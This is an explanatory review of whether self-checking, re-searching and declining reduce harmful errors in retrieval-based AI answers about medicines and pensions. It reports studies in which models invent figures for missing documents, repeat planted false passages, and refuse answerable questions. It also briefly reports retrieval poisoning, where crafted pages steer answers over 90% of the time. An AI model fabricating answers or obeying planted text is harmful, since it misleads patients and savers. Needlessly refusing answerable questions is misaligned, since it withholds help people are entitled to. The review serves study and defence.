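# Self-evaluation and fallback in retrieval-based AI: do they reduce harmful errors in answers about health and money?

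## What are self-evaluation, refinement and fallback, and what makes an error harmful?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A RAG system searches a collection of documents for relevant passages, and the language model writes an answer from them. The documents can be newer and more reliable than what the model learned in training, and the user can read them. Doctors already use several clinical tools that work this way, and developers are building others for finance.

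Many systems add steps to this core process. In self-evaluation, the system judges its sources or its draft before the user sees an answer. In refinement, it searches again or rewrites the draft because a check found a fault. Fallback is what the system does instead of giving its normal answer, such as declining, answering in part, asking the user a question, showing only the source, or handing over to a person. Researchers use the term "abstention" for cases where a system declines because it lacks evidence or certainty.

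Plain RAG still produces wrong answers, so developers add self-evaluation, refinement and fallback. *Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG* (2026) argues that a system that searches once and writes once cannot recognise its own failures, and that for a finance professional a wrong answer is worse than no answer. It is much less settled whether the extra steps help when someone's health or money depends on the answer, partly because "help" can mean several things.

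### Two questions on their way through the system

A person who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has a headache and some ibuprofen, and types, "May I take this painkiller with my blood thinner?" Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin, so a good answer is that they should not take it without asking a doctor or pharmacist. Someone else, in the UK, types, "What tax do I pay if I withdraw my pension early?" The answer depends on their age, because a withdrawal before the legal minimum age for taking money out of a private pension usually counts as an unauthorised payment, which is taxed much more heavily than ordinary income.

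The system first uses a retriever, a program that matches the question to text of similar meaning, to pull candidate passages from a collection. Typically, it finds about 200 candidates among millions of documents (*Covering the Unseen*, 2026). The system then ranks them and keeps about five, usually just the highest-ranked ones. The language model receives the question and those five passages and writes a draft. In plain RAG, the draft goes straight to the user.

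Any of these steps can fail. The ranking may keep five passages about the right dose of ibuprofen and drop the one about blood thinners. The pension search may return a page on American retirement accounts, which have a different age limit and penalty. Even when the passages are fine, the model may leave out a condition when it writes the answer. *Aegis* (2026), which describes a prototype chatbot on lung cancer risk, concludes that evaluators should check the choice of sources and the support for the answer separately, because having a retrieval step doesn't establish that either is sound.

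After ranking its sources and before drafting an answer, the system should check them. It can check for sufficient context. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient for a question exactly when the information in it supports some plausible answer to that question. A running system can use this test because it doesn't require knowing the true answer. However, a text can be sufficient and still be false. For example, an old page that states a definite but superseded pension age would pass. Text that appears to answer the question but is false, outdated or about a different case is called misleading context, and a sufficiency check cannot detect it. When the text is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, and the model's own knowledge does not fill the gap, Joren and colleagues want the model to abstain or ask for more information. The pension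 question as typed leaves out the person's age, so the model should ask for it.

Before delivering an answer, the system checks the statements in its draft against the passages and looks for anything missing. *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"* (2026) describes one version, which instructs the model to decide whether to retrieve, label each passage as relevant or not, write a draft with a reflection beside it, criticise the draft, and rewrite it if the criticism calls for it. None of these five stages lets the system decline to answer, so a system can have self-evaluation and refinement without fallback. It then delivers the rewritten draft even if the rewrite did not fix the fault.

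The right refinement depends on where the error arose. If the model never received the warfarin passage, rewriting the draft is unlikely to help and the system needs to search again. A rewrite may be enough if the model had the passage but didn't use it. *Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG* splits the work among three agents (copies of a model with separate instructions) for retrieval, reasoning and judging, so that the system can diagnose whether retrieval or reasoning failed before it tries a repair.

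When the repair fails, the system uses a fallback. For the painkiller, it might show the warning from the drug's leaflet without comment, or send the person to a pharmacist. For the pension, it might explain the rule and leave the calculation to an adviser. Existing chatbots do not always decline consistently. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* tested Google's Gemini by entering each question about cancer medicines three times, and Gemini occasionally refused to answer once, twice or all three times.

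### What can come out at the end

Each question can end in one of five ways.

| Result | Ibuprofen with warfarin | Early pension withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Warns of bleeding and says to ask a doctor or pharmacist first | Explains the minimum age and the charge for withdrawing before it |
| Harmless error | Gives the right warning but the wrong year for warfarin's approval | Gives the right tax but the wrong year for the law |
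| Harmful error | Says the combination is safe | Says only ordinary income tax applies |
| Justified decline | Has found only dosing pages, and refers the person to a pharmacist | Has found only an outdated page, and refers the person to an adviser |
| Over-refusal | Has the leaflet with its clear warning, and declines anyway | Has the current rules and the person's age, and declines anyway |

A harmful error is a wrong or incomplete answer that could injure a person's health or cost them money if they acted on it. An answer can be harmful in this sense even if nobody acts on it. Harmful errors are a narrower category than faulty answers. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that Draelos and colleagues rated between 21.6% and 43.2% of four chatbots' answers to patients' questions as problematic, depending on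 the chatbot, but only 5% to 13% as unsafe.

Evaluators of systems that can decline to answer usually report coverage, which is the share of questions the system answers, and selective accuracy, which is the share of those answers that are correct. Here are ten invented questions, put to one system without a fallback and then with each of two fallbacks.

| Question | No fallback | Fallback A | Fallback B |
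|---|---|---|---|
| May I take ibuprofen with warfarin? | Harmful error | Harmful error | Justified decline |
| What tax do I pay if I withdraw my pension early? | Harmful error | Harmful error | Justified decline |
| How long does a cold last? | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| What is an annuity? | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| What does a blood thinner do? | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| What is compound interest? | Correct | Correct | Correct |
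| What is a normal body temperature? | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| What is a credit score? | Correct | Over-refusal | Over-refusal |
| When did doctors first prescribe warfarin? | Harmless error | Justified decline | Harmless error |
| Who founded the first pension fund? | Harmless error | Justified decline | Harmless error |
| Coverage | 10 of 10 (100%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Selective accuracy | 6 of 10 (60%) | 5 of 7 (71%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |
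| Harmful errors | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The two fallbacks score the same on coverage and selective accuracy, and both beat the system that always answers. But fallback A has only stopped answering history questions, so it still tells a person on warfarin that ibuprofen is fine. Over-refusals are also hard to count because nobody sees the withheld answer in ordinary use, so evaluators have to make the system answer anyway and grade the result.

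### Omission, commission and severity

An answer makes an error of commission when it recommends something the person should not do, such as telling somebody on warfarin to take ibuprofen. It makes an error of omission when it fails to recommend something they should do. For example, an answer might correctly say to avoid ibuprofen but not mention that black stools can be a sign of internal bleeding and need urgent care. Every sentence in that answer is true, and a check that only compares the draft with its sources will pass it.

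In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a medical benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule) around this distinction. They took 100 real consultations in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and made 1,000 variants of them. Specialists then rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic, by how far the benefit outweighs the harm. The benchmark measures precision, the share of recommended actions that are appropriate, which falls with errors of commission. It also measures recall, the share of needed actions that the system recommends, which falls with omissions. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in their test. They also scored a hypothetical adviser who declines to recommend anything, and found that this could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, even though such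 an adviser makes no errors of commission.

Error frequency alone would still be misleading, because errors differ in severity. Wu and colleagues grade harm with definitions from the World Health Organization and give mild, moderate and severe errors increasing weights. With weights of 1, 3 and 9, chosen here only as an illustration, a system with eight mild errors scores 8 and a system with one severe error scores 9, so the system with fewer errors ranks worse. The choice of weights is a value judgement, and different weights can reverse a ranking. Using a plain count is also a value judgement, because it gives a needless urine test and a major bleed equal weight.

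### How much error there is to remove

OpenAI has said that more than 200 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI chatbots give misleading medical advice 50% of the time, study finds*. Some people act on chatbots' answers about money. WNYC's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* describes a man who asked a chatbot whether to pay down debt or put more into his retirement account, and did what it suggested.

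In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, fields where misinformation is common. BMJ Open published their audit in April 2026. An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay reader to ineffective treatment or harm if followed without professional guidance, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. Experts judged 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026). The chatbots refused two questions out of 250.

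Those figures probably overstate the everyday error rate today. The researchers wrote the questions to push the models towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have affected the results. The models were also old, and included ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from November 2022 (Hedrih, 2026, *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*). Newer models look better in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which tested them on patients' questions about respiratory illness. 88.0% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers were clinically acceptable and 3.3% contained a major safety error, compared with 74.0% and 10.0% for Grok 4.1. These questions differ from the BMJ Open ones, so the gap between the two studies doesn't measure improvement, and one major safety error in 30 answers is still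 a lot given how many questions ChatGPT answers.

The nearest equivalent for money is a UK test from July 2026. Saturn, a technology firm, had an experienced paraplanner (someone who prepares research and reports for financial advisers) put 121 questions to 18 models, five times each. An answer passed only if it contained every figure, deadline, rule and warning that a qualified adviser would consider essential. The Indian newspaper Mint reports that on average 43% of answers from the 17 current models passed. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that the pass rate was 54% on the easiest questions and 12% on the hardest, and that the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 61% overall.

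The 57% failure rate is not a rate of harmful errors, because one missing warning is enough to fail an otherwise sound answer. In Randall's breakdown, 55.5% of the failures were incomplete answers or missing figures, limits or deadlines, and 6.1% were invented rules. Some failures were dangerous, however, and Mint reports that one piece of pension advice would have exposed the saver to an unauthorised-payment charge of up to £17,500, the same risk as in the pension question above. Saturn also has a commercial interest in the result. According to its page for *Artificial Authority* (2026), it sells AI software to financial advice firms, which compete with free chatbots for the same savers.

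Neither test isolates the effect of retrieval or self-checking. That would require running the same model on the same questions with and without each step. The two tests measure how much error remains, but not how much of it a check would remove.

### Three claims about safety

A developer who says that self-evaluation or fallback makes answers safer may mean only that the system gets more benchmark questions right, or that its selective accuracy (its accuracy on the questions it chooses to answer) rises. Comparing the system with and without the mechanism can establish this fairly easily.

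A stronger claim is that fewer harmful answers reach users. Better scores do not guarantee this, as fallback A showed. Results from real chatbots suggest the same gap. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* compared five chatbots on 58 questions about vegetarian and vegan diets and found significant differences in accuracy but no significant difference in safety between any two of them. With so few questions, a real difference in safety could easily have gone undetected. Establishing the stronger claim requires qualified people to rate the answers for harm and severity, including harm from omissions, and to count what happens when the system declines to answer.

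The strongest claim about these mechanisms is that they reduce the number of people who come to harm. That number also depends on what people ask, whether they understand the reply and act on it, and whether a pharmacist or a pension provider stops them in time. Carsten Eickhoff, in The Straits Times' *AI chatbots are pretty bad at dishing out health advice*, describes a study that Nature Medicine published in February 2026. The chatbots on their own reached the right medical answer almost 95% of the time, but people who used them did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people without a chatbot. Ratings of answers can't show whether fewer people are harmed. To find that out, researchers have to count harms such as bleeds and tax charges among people who used the system with the mechanisms and people who used it without them.

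## Can the system tell when its sources are not good enough to answer from?

The system can tell only some of the time. Models often decline to answer when the retrieved passages lack the answer, but the rate depends heavily on the model and the task. They do much worse when a passage contains a wrong answer. For the person asking about warfarin and ibuprofen, a wrong passage is the bigger danger, because the system then gives a harmful answer with a source attached.

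### Deciding whether the text is enough

Joren and colleagues' test of sufficient context checks only whether the text supports some plausible answer. An answer is plausible if it could answer the question, so the answer to a question about a birthplace must be a place.

They also allow the facts to come from several passages, but the text must contain every link between them. A text that gives the birthplace of Bob's mother is not sufficient for a question about Bob's birthplace. If the text supports several answers, it must also contain what the reader needs to choose between them. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for a question about which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille. Under a strict reading of these rules, a leaflet that warns against taking ibuprofen with anticoagulants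 is not sufficient for a question about taking it with warfarin unless the leaflet also says that warfarin is an anticoagulant.

To apply the definition to thousands of cases, Joren and colleagues had a model label each one, given the question, the text, instructions and one worked example. They tested this on 115 cases they had labelled by hand. The cases were meant to be hard, and the text often mentioned the name in the question without answering it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, agreed with the human labels in 93% of cases, or all but about eight. With so few cases, the true accuracy could be anywhere from roughly 87% to 96%. The questions also came from general-knowledge benchmarks, so the 93% may not carry over to drug leaflets or tax rules.

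Even a perfect labeller would still pass the superseded pension page, so catching false text needs a different check.

### What models did with insufficient text

In 2024, retrieval made models decline to answer less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, since a model that has found the answer should stop declining. But Joren and colleagues found that when the retrieved text was insufficient, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they declined. The researchers suspect that having any text at all makes a model more confident.

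Declining whenever the label is "insufficient" would discard many correct answers, because the models were right on 35–62% of the questions with insufficient text. Often the model could answer from its training or fill in a missing link, such as the fact that warfarin is an anticoagulant. In other cases it may have been right by chance, since a guess on a yes/no question has a 50% chance of being correct. This should concern anyone who relies on benchmark scores for health questions, because a lucky guess on a question like "May I take this painkiller with my blood thinner?" is scored as fully correct.

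Joren and colleagues therefore combined the label with the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. A simple statistical model (a logistic regression) uses both to predict whether the answer is wrong, and the system declines to answer when the predicted risk is above a chosen threshold. Compared with using the model's estimate alone, this raised accuracy on the questions the system answered by 2–10%. The largest gain was on questions that combine several facts from Wikipedia, when Gemma 27B, a smaller Google model, answered only those it was surest about. On a harder set of questions, the same model gained nothing, and the regression gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero.

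So the label is useful, but it improves selective accuracy only modestly. That improvement may not reduce harmful errors, since fallback A in the earlier example raised selective accuracy without preventing either harmful error.

### Training and searching for a clearer "no"

Later work tries to build the decision about whether to answer into the model or the search. Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, trained a small model on each question with four amounts of evidence: none that helps, part of what it needs, just enough, and more than enough. The model learned to abstain with the first two and answer with the last two. On separate questions that lacked the necessary evidence, it gave unsupported answers 9.5% of the time, against 10.1% for the nearest competing method. That gap is too small to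 recommend one method over the other. The comparison with ordinary training is more informative. A model trained only on answerable questions never abstained when it had too little evidence, so models seem to need examples of when not to answer.

In *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026) changed the search instead. Most retrievers look for text similar in meaning to the question, and they always return something, even if nothing in the collection answers it. In their system, the model writes its own keyword searches with AND, OR and NOT, reads the results, and searches again. A search for "warfarin AND ibuprofen" that returns nothing is a much clearer sign of missing evidence than five pages about ibuprofen doses. They report that the system gave fewer unsupported answers in tests where the evidence had been removed from the collection. On a large Wikipedia collection,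 accuracy was about the same as with a conventional hybrid search (71.7% against 71.6%).

Members of the public write "blood thinner" where leaflets use "anticoagulant", so a model writing keyword searches has to supply the right synonyms. Zeng and colleagues found that keyword search performed worse than conventional search when weaker models wrote the queries. They tested only Wikipedia questions, and the results might differ for medical or tax documents.

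### How well do models decline?

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, tested whether more than 30 models could tell when their sources were not good enough to answer from. They took questions that strong models could answer and introduced one of six kinds of flaw. For example, they deleted a necessary fact, made the text give two different revenue figures, or asked about a company division that does not exist. Each kind of flaw came in three strengths. The mildest left the question answerable, so a model that declined every question would also do badly.

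Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy with one document, at 73.0%. With several documents, its accuracy fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at 47.4%. The lower figures are more relevant because real RAG systems nearly always pass several documents to the model.

However, Muhamed and colleagues only counted a refusal as correct if the model also named the right flaw. For safety that is too strict, because a person who gets no answer is equally protected from a bad one whatever reason the model gives. With one document, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, yet it named the right flaw in only about 54% of cases. (It also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions, so nobody should copy its settings.)

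The reason matters because the system should search again if a fact is missing from the passages, but ask the user if the question is ambiguous. The models often chose "missing information" when the real problem was ambiguity or the wrong level of detail. A system that makes this mistake with the pension question will search for more pages about pensions when it should ask how old the person is.

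Bigger models were not reliably better at refusing, and letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason for longer improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. Training did seem to help. The models in this test all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the best current models. The scores are better evidence that a model's skill at answering can differ from its skill at declining.

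The same split appears with financial documents. *Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025) introduces FailSafeQA, a benchmark built from the annual reports of US companies. It has 220 examples, each in several versions that a careless user might produce. Some versions contain spelling mistakes or a badly scanned report, and the model should still answer. In others, the upload failed or the user attached the wrong report, and the model should say so and decline to answer.

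All 24 models were better at answering than at declining. OpenAI's o3-mini handled the messy versions best, giving an acceptable answer to every one of them in 90% of examples, but it made something up 41% of the time when the report was missing or wrong. GPT-4o failed to decline properly in 53% of those cases. It declined correctly half the time when the user asked a plain question, but only a quarter of the time when the user wanted a piece of writing such as a blog post.

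Surprisingly, most models handled a missing report worse than a wrong one. Missing reports are easier to guard against, because ordinary software can detect a failed upload before the model receives the question, while no similar check can catch a wrong report.

Kamble and colleagues work for the company Writer, whose finance model ranked first overall. The overall score gives more weight to declining than to answering, which is defensible for finance. With equal weights, the published figures would put Qwen2.5-32B, a free model from Alibaba, level with Writer's model. The models date from early 2025 or before, and questions about annual reports are very different from a saver's question about tax. Still, it is a bad sign that so many models invented figures for a document they didn't have.

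### Searching again instead of declining

If the passages are poor, the system can also try to find better ones. Corrective RAG (CRAG), which Yan and colleagues proposed in 2024, is the standard example. After the first search, a small model scores each passage for relevance to the question, and the system compares the scores with an upper and a lower threshold.

- If at least one passage scores above the upper threshold, the system keeps what it has found. It splits the text into short strips and drops the strips that do not bear on the question.
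- If every passage scores below the lower threshold, the system discards them all, rewrites the question as a search query and searches the web.
- If the scores fall in between, it does both and gives the model the combined text.

This would help with the American retirement page that turned up for the British pension question, if the scorer gave it a low score. It might not help with five pages on ibuprofen doses, which could easily score well because they are about the right drug, even though none mentions blood thinners. Joren and colleagues object that systems of this type score relevance without formally defining it, and "relevant" can mean anything from being on the same topic to containing the answer. CRAG in its original form also cannot decline to answer. Once it has searched the web, the model writes an answer from whatever came back.

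*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on what such repairs achieve in medicine. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, each answered 200 questions twice, once without retrieval and once with 16 retrieved passages. Half of the questions came from real patients, and half followed the style of the US medical licensing exam. Eighteen medical experts then made 80,502 separate judgements about the answers.

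Most of the problems began with the search. Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, meaning they supported at least part of something a correct answer must contain. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. Together, the passages covered a third of the necessary content. The search worked better for patients' questions, with 28% of passages relevant, than for exam questions, with 15%, probably because the main point of an exam question is hidden in a long case history.

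The models then chose badly from the passages available to them. GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per question. It used about half of the relevant passages, and Llama used little more than a quarter.

The answers were slightly worse with retrieval than without it. The share of GPT-4o's answers that contained no factual error fell from 68% to 62%, and Llama's fell by one point from 39.5%. Llama also covered 5.4 percentage points less of the necessary content, while GPT-4o lost only 0.4 points. GPT-4o's six-point drop in error-free answers amounts to 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately about what counted as a factual error, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain. The loss of content deserves more attention than it usually gets, because omissions made up most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in medical advice.

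Retrieval helped when the search found support for a necessary statement and the model cited that support. In these cases, GPT-4o included 71.7% of the necessary statements, compared with 68.2% when it answered without retrieval. Llama included 56.9%, compared with 50.5% without retrieval.

Kim and colleagues then tried two repairs that resemble parts of CRAG. One is a filter, trained on the experts' labels, that removes irrelevant passages. The other uses the model's first answer as the search query. Neither gave consistent gains alone. With both, Llama beat its no-retrieval score on five sets of exam questions by between 1.1 and 12 percentage points, and the gain was statistically significant on four. GPT-4o improved on only two sets, by 3.4 and 6.6 points. On the other three it already scored 86% or more without retrieval, so it had less room to improve.

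These gains are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of six settings for the number of passages. They are also gains in exam accuracy, so they don't show whether the repairs restored the content that retrieval had pushed out of the answers. Searching with a first draft is also risky, because if the draft wrongly says that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, the new search may well find pages that seem to agree.

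### When the passage is wrong

The evidence discussed so far has been missing or off the point. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested whether models treat false evidence any differently. The experiment gave a model the same questions with different sets of five passages. In the missing-evidence version, all five were on topic but none contained the answer. In the misleading version, Setiawan took a passage that contained the right answer and replaced that answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another singer's name. The other four passages did not contain the right answer, so nothing in the text contradicted the wrong one. The model should decline to answer in both versions.

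When instructed to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information, three small models answered 1% or less of the questions with missing evidence, but 41.6% of those with the misleading passage. Of the answers they gave with the misleading passage, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct.

The table compares this result with those of four other policies. The right-hand column shows the correct answers lost, counted among questions that the model had got right from good passages under the plain instruction to abstain.

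| Policy | Questions answered from a misleading passage | Correct answers withheld when the passages are good |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 58.2% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 0% (the baseline) |
| Instruction to reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 5.3% |
| Decline if the answer conflicts with the model's memory | 13.3% | 49.8% |
| Decline if a passage contradicts the model's memory | 14.0% | 31.0% |

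The instruction to abstain fails because it has the model check whether the text contains enough information, and the text does. Reasoning at length about the same question barely helps.

The policies in the bottom two rows add a second pass, in which the model answers from memory alone. If it is confident, the system compares that answer either with the answer from the passages or with the passages themselves. This blocks most of the misleading passages, but it also withholds between a third and a half of the good answers. It cannot work when the model's memory and the passage contain the same mistake. This can happen with a superseded rule, such as an old pension age, which may remain both in the training data and on a page that nobody has updated. Setiawan presents the two checks as diagnostic tools and does not recommend either for real use.

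The models had between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), far fewer than the large commercial systems, and the questions were general knowledge. Larger models may resist false evidence better, but Setiawan cites 2024 work by Xie and colleagues that gives some reason to doubt this. It found that the leading models of the time readily followed false evidence when it was coherent, even if it contradicted what they had learned in training.

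The style of a source, as well as its content, can affect whether a model accepts its errors. A study in *The Lancet Digital Health* found that models accepted false medical claims 46% of the time when the claims were in clinical language and 9% of the time when they were in casual language. The study did not test a complete retrieval system, but its finding is a concern for medical RAG because medical collections consist almost entirely of clinical language. A mistake in a discharge note or an old guideline would therefore be written in the style that models are more likely to accept.

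### Conflicting, outdated and commercially slanted sources

Real searches return messier results than one false passage among four empty ones. Setiawan quotes figures from Liu and colleagues showing that about a quarter of the texts retrieved from the web for a question contain conflicting information. A conflict can help by giving the system a sign that something is wrong. Under the definition of sufficient context, contradictory text that doesn't settle the matter is insufficient, so a good labeller should flag it.

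The main medical study of conflicting sources, *When Evidence Contradicts* (2025), is less conclusive than it looks. Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues asked five open models standard patient questions about more than 1,000 medicines, such as how to take them and what side effects they have. The models answered from abstracts of medical papers published between 1975 and 2025, and the researchers checked the answers against official Australian patient leaflets. They compared answers based on the five abstracts most similar to the question with answers based on the five that most contradicted the other abstracts found for it.

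With the contradictory abstracts, the answers shared fewer words with the leaflets. Javadi and colleagues report an average drop of 18.2%, but the scores in their results table give about 12%. Contradiction itself probably explains only a small part of that drop, because overlap still fell by about 9% when they used the five *least* contradictory abstracts. This is presumably because choosing abstracts by how much they contradict each other ignores how well they fit the question. Shared words are also a poor measure of safety, since an answer that loses only the word "not" from a warning would score almost perfectly.

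The study also does not show how outdated evidence affects answers, because it does not compare answers from old abstracts with answers from new ones. Its results suggest that preferring recent papers would not remove conflicts, since abstracts published since 2010 had higher contradiction scores than those from before 2000. This difference may reflect both the growth of research and the overturning of older advice.

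Dates are often easier to handle for money questions than for medical ones. Tax rules and pension ages have start and end dates, so a system can discard pages from the wrong tax year before the model reads them. This requires reliable dates for the rules as well as the pages, because a page published last month may still describe last year's rule. A date filter is cruder in medicine, because a new small trial doesn't automatically outweigh an older guideline.

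Commercially slanted pages are harder still, because they can be current, relevant and consistent with one another. Suppose a firm charges people a fee for early access to their pensions. Its website will probably give a definite answer to the pension question, and may mention the tax charge only in the small print. The page would score well for relevance and pass a sufficiency check. Setiawan cites research by Wan and colleagues which found that language models choose evidence by its relevance and give little weight to its credibility. Setiawan also suggests comparing several passages or running a second, independent search, but agreement between pages means little if ten firms with the same interest wrote them.

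Someone with a strong enough interest in the answer can write pages designed to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues added five such passages per question to a collection, and the system gave the wrong answer they had chosen more than 90% of the time.

The most dependable protection is probably to control the collection, for example by admitting only official drug leaflets and the tax authority's own pages, and replacing them when they change. That keeps out most sellers' pages and most planted text before any model has to judge them. CRAG's web search then becomes a risk, because it returns to the open web whenever the trusted collection lacks an answer. A system limited to official pages should decline to answer in those cases, which will be fairly common because official pages leave many ordinary questions unanswered.

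## Can the system tell when its own answer is wrong?

The system can catch some of its wrong answers, mostly those where the model would have answered differently on another try. It misses many of the errors that the model makes every time. Self-checks are still needed when the sources are well chosen, because a model can misread a good drug leaflet or add a tax rule that appears in none of the retrieved passages.

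### Confidence from a single draft

The simplest check is to have the model state how sure it is. Given the question, the passages and the draft answer, it writes something like "fairly sure", "4 out of 5" or "90%". This works with any model and adds only a few words to the output. However, the model generates this rating in the same way as the rest of the answer, and nothing guarantees that it matches how often the model is right. A model that learned an outdated pension age in training may well say it is 95% sure of it.

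The system can also check a draft using the probabilities that the model computed while writing it. A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If the draft's tokens had low probabilities on average, the draft may be wrong. But this average reflects uncertainty about wording as well as facts. A model that always advises against ibuprofen could open its reply with "No", "Avoid" or "You shouldn't", and each may get a modest probability because the others would also fit. And in a long answer about pensions, one low-probability digit in the tax rate hardly changes the average.

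In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues proposed P(True), a method that asks the model directly whether its own answer is true. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The model writes several answers, then is shown the full list and its most probable answer, and asked whether that answer is true or false. The score is the probability it gives to "true". Adding up to 20 solved examples to the instructions improves the score. Wording matters less with this method, but the model judges the answer with the same knowledge it used to write it, so a false fact from its training affects both steps.

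### Disagreement among repeated answers

Models generate tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Farquhar and colleagues use this variation to find what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model asked about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, though the instructions were identical.

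Their measure, semantic entropy, takes three steps. The system first has the model answer the question about ten times. It then groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. A language model decides this, so "Avoid ibuprofen" and "You shouldn't take ibuprofen" count as one answer. Finally, the system calculates how spread out the groups are:

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

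Here p is the share of answers in each group, and the sum runs over all groups. (The full version weights answers by their token probabilities, but counting them works about as well.)

Suppose ten answers to the warfarin question split into seven that advise against ibuprofen, two that call it safe, and one that calls it safe for a few days. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which give entropy terms of 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23. These add up to a semantic entropy of 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed in meaning. A system that rejects anything above 0.5 would reject this draft, even if it was one of the seven correct answers.

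If all ten answers wrongly call ibuprofen safe, the semantic entropy score is 0, the same as for ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't help with errors a model makes systematically. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on a benchmark of common misconceptions, which models tend to repeat confidently. The average was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, but the scores overlapped so much that they were a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

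Retrieval may make this problem worse. Farquhar and colleagues did not give their models the source passages, because with them the models made too few mistakes to study. In a RAG system, all ten answers come from the same five passages. If one of those passages contains a false answer, the model may repeat it ten times. Setiawan's small models often repeated a planted error, and asking again would not have removed the passage that caused it.

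### Two ways to grade a confidence score

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. In a well-calibrated system, answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, calculate it by sorting answers into ten bands of confidence and finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

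expected calibration error = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in a band and N is the total. For example, suppose a system gives 60 answers at 95% confidence and gets 48 (80%) right, then gives 40 at 65% confidence and gets 26 (65%) right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and 0, so the error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 points.

A perfectly calibrated confidence score can still be useless for catching mistakes. If a system is right 80% of the time and attaches "80%" to every answer, its calibration error is zero, but users can't tell from the score which answers are wrong. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and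 0.5 is no better than chance.

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) includes an extreme case. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba, answered 80.3% of one set of questions about medical images correctly, but its confidence, calculated from repeated answers, averaged 100%. Its calibration error was 19.7 points. Its AUROC was 0.500, which means its confidence scores were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Subtracting 20 points from every score would nearly eliminate the calibration error but would not help identify the wrong answers.

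In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy had a higher average AUROC (0.790) than the older methods, P(True) (0.698) and entropy calculated from token probabilities (0.691). The tests used five sets of questions and were run on models from 2023, so these averages are weak evidence about current systems.

### How many errors do the checks catch?

In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, She, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked five recent Chinese models to rate their certainty on medical exam questions, without retrieval. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) at the bank BNY tested several checks on financial text and other material. The bank has to decide how many answers its staff can review by hand.

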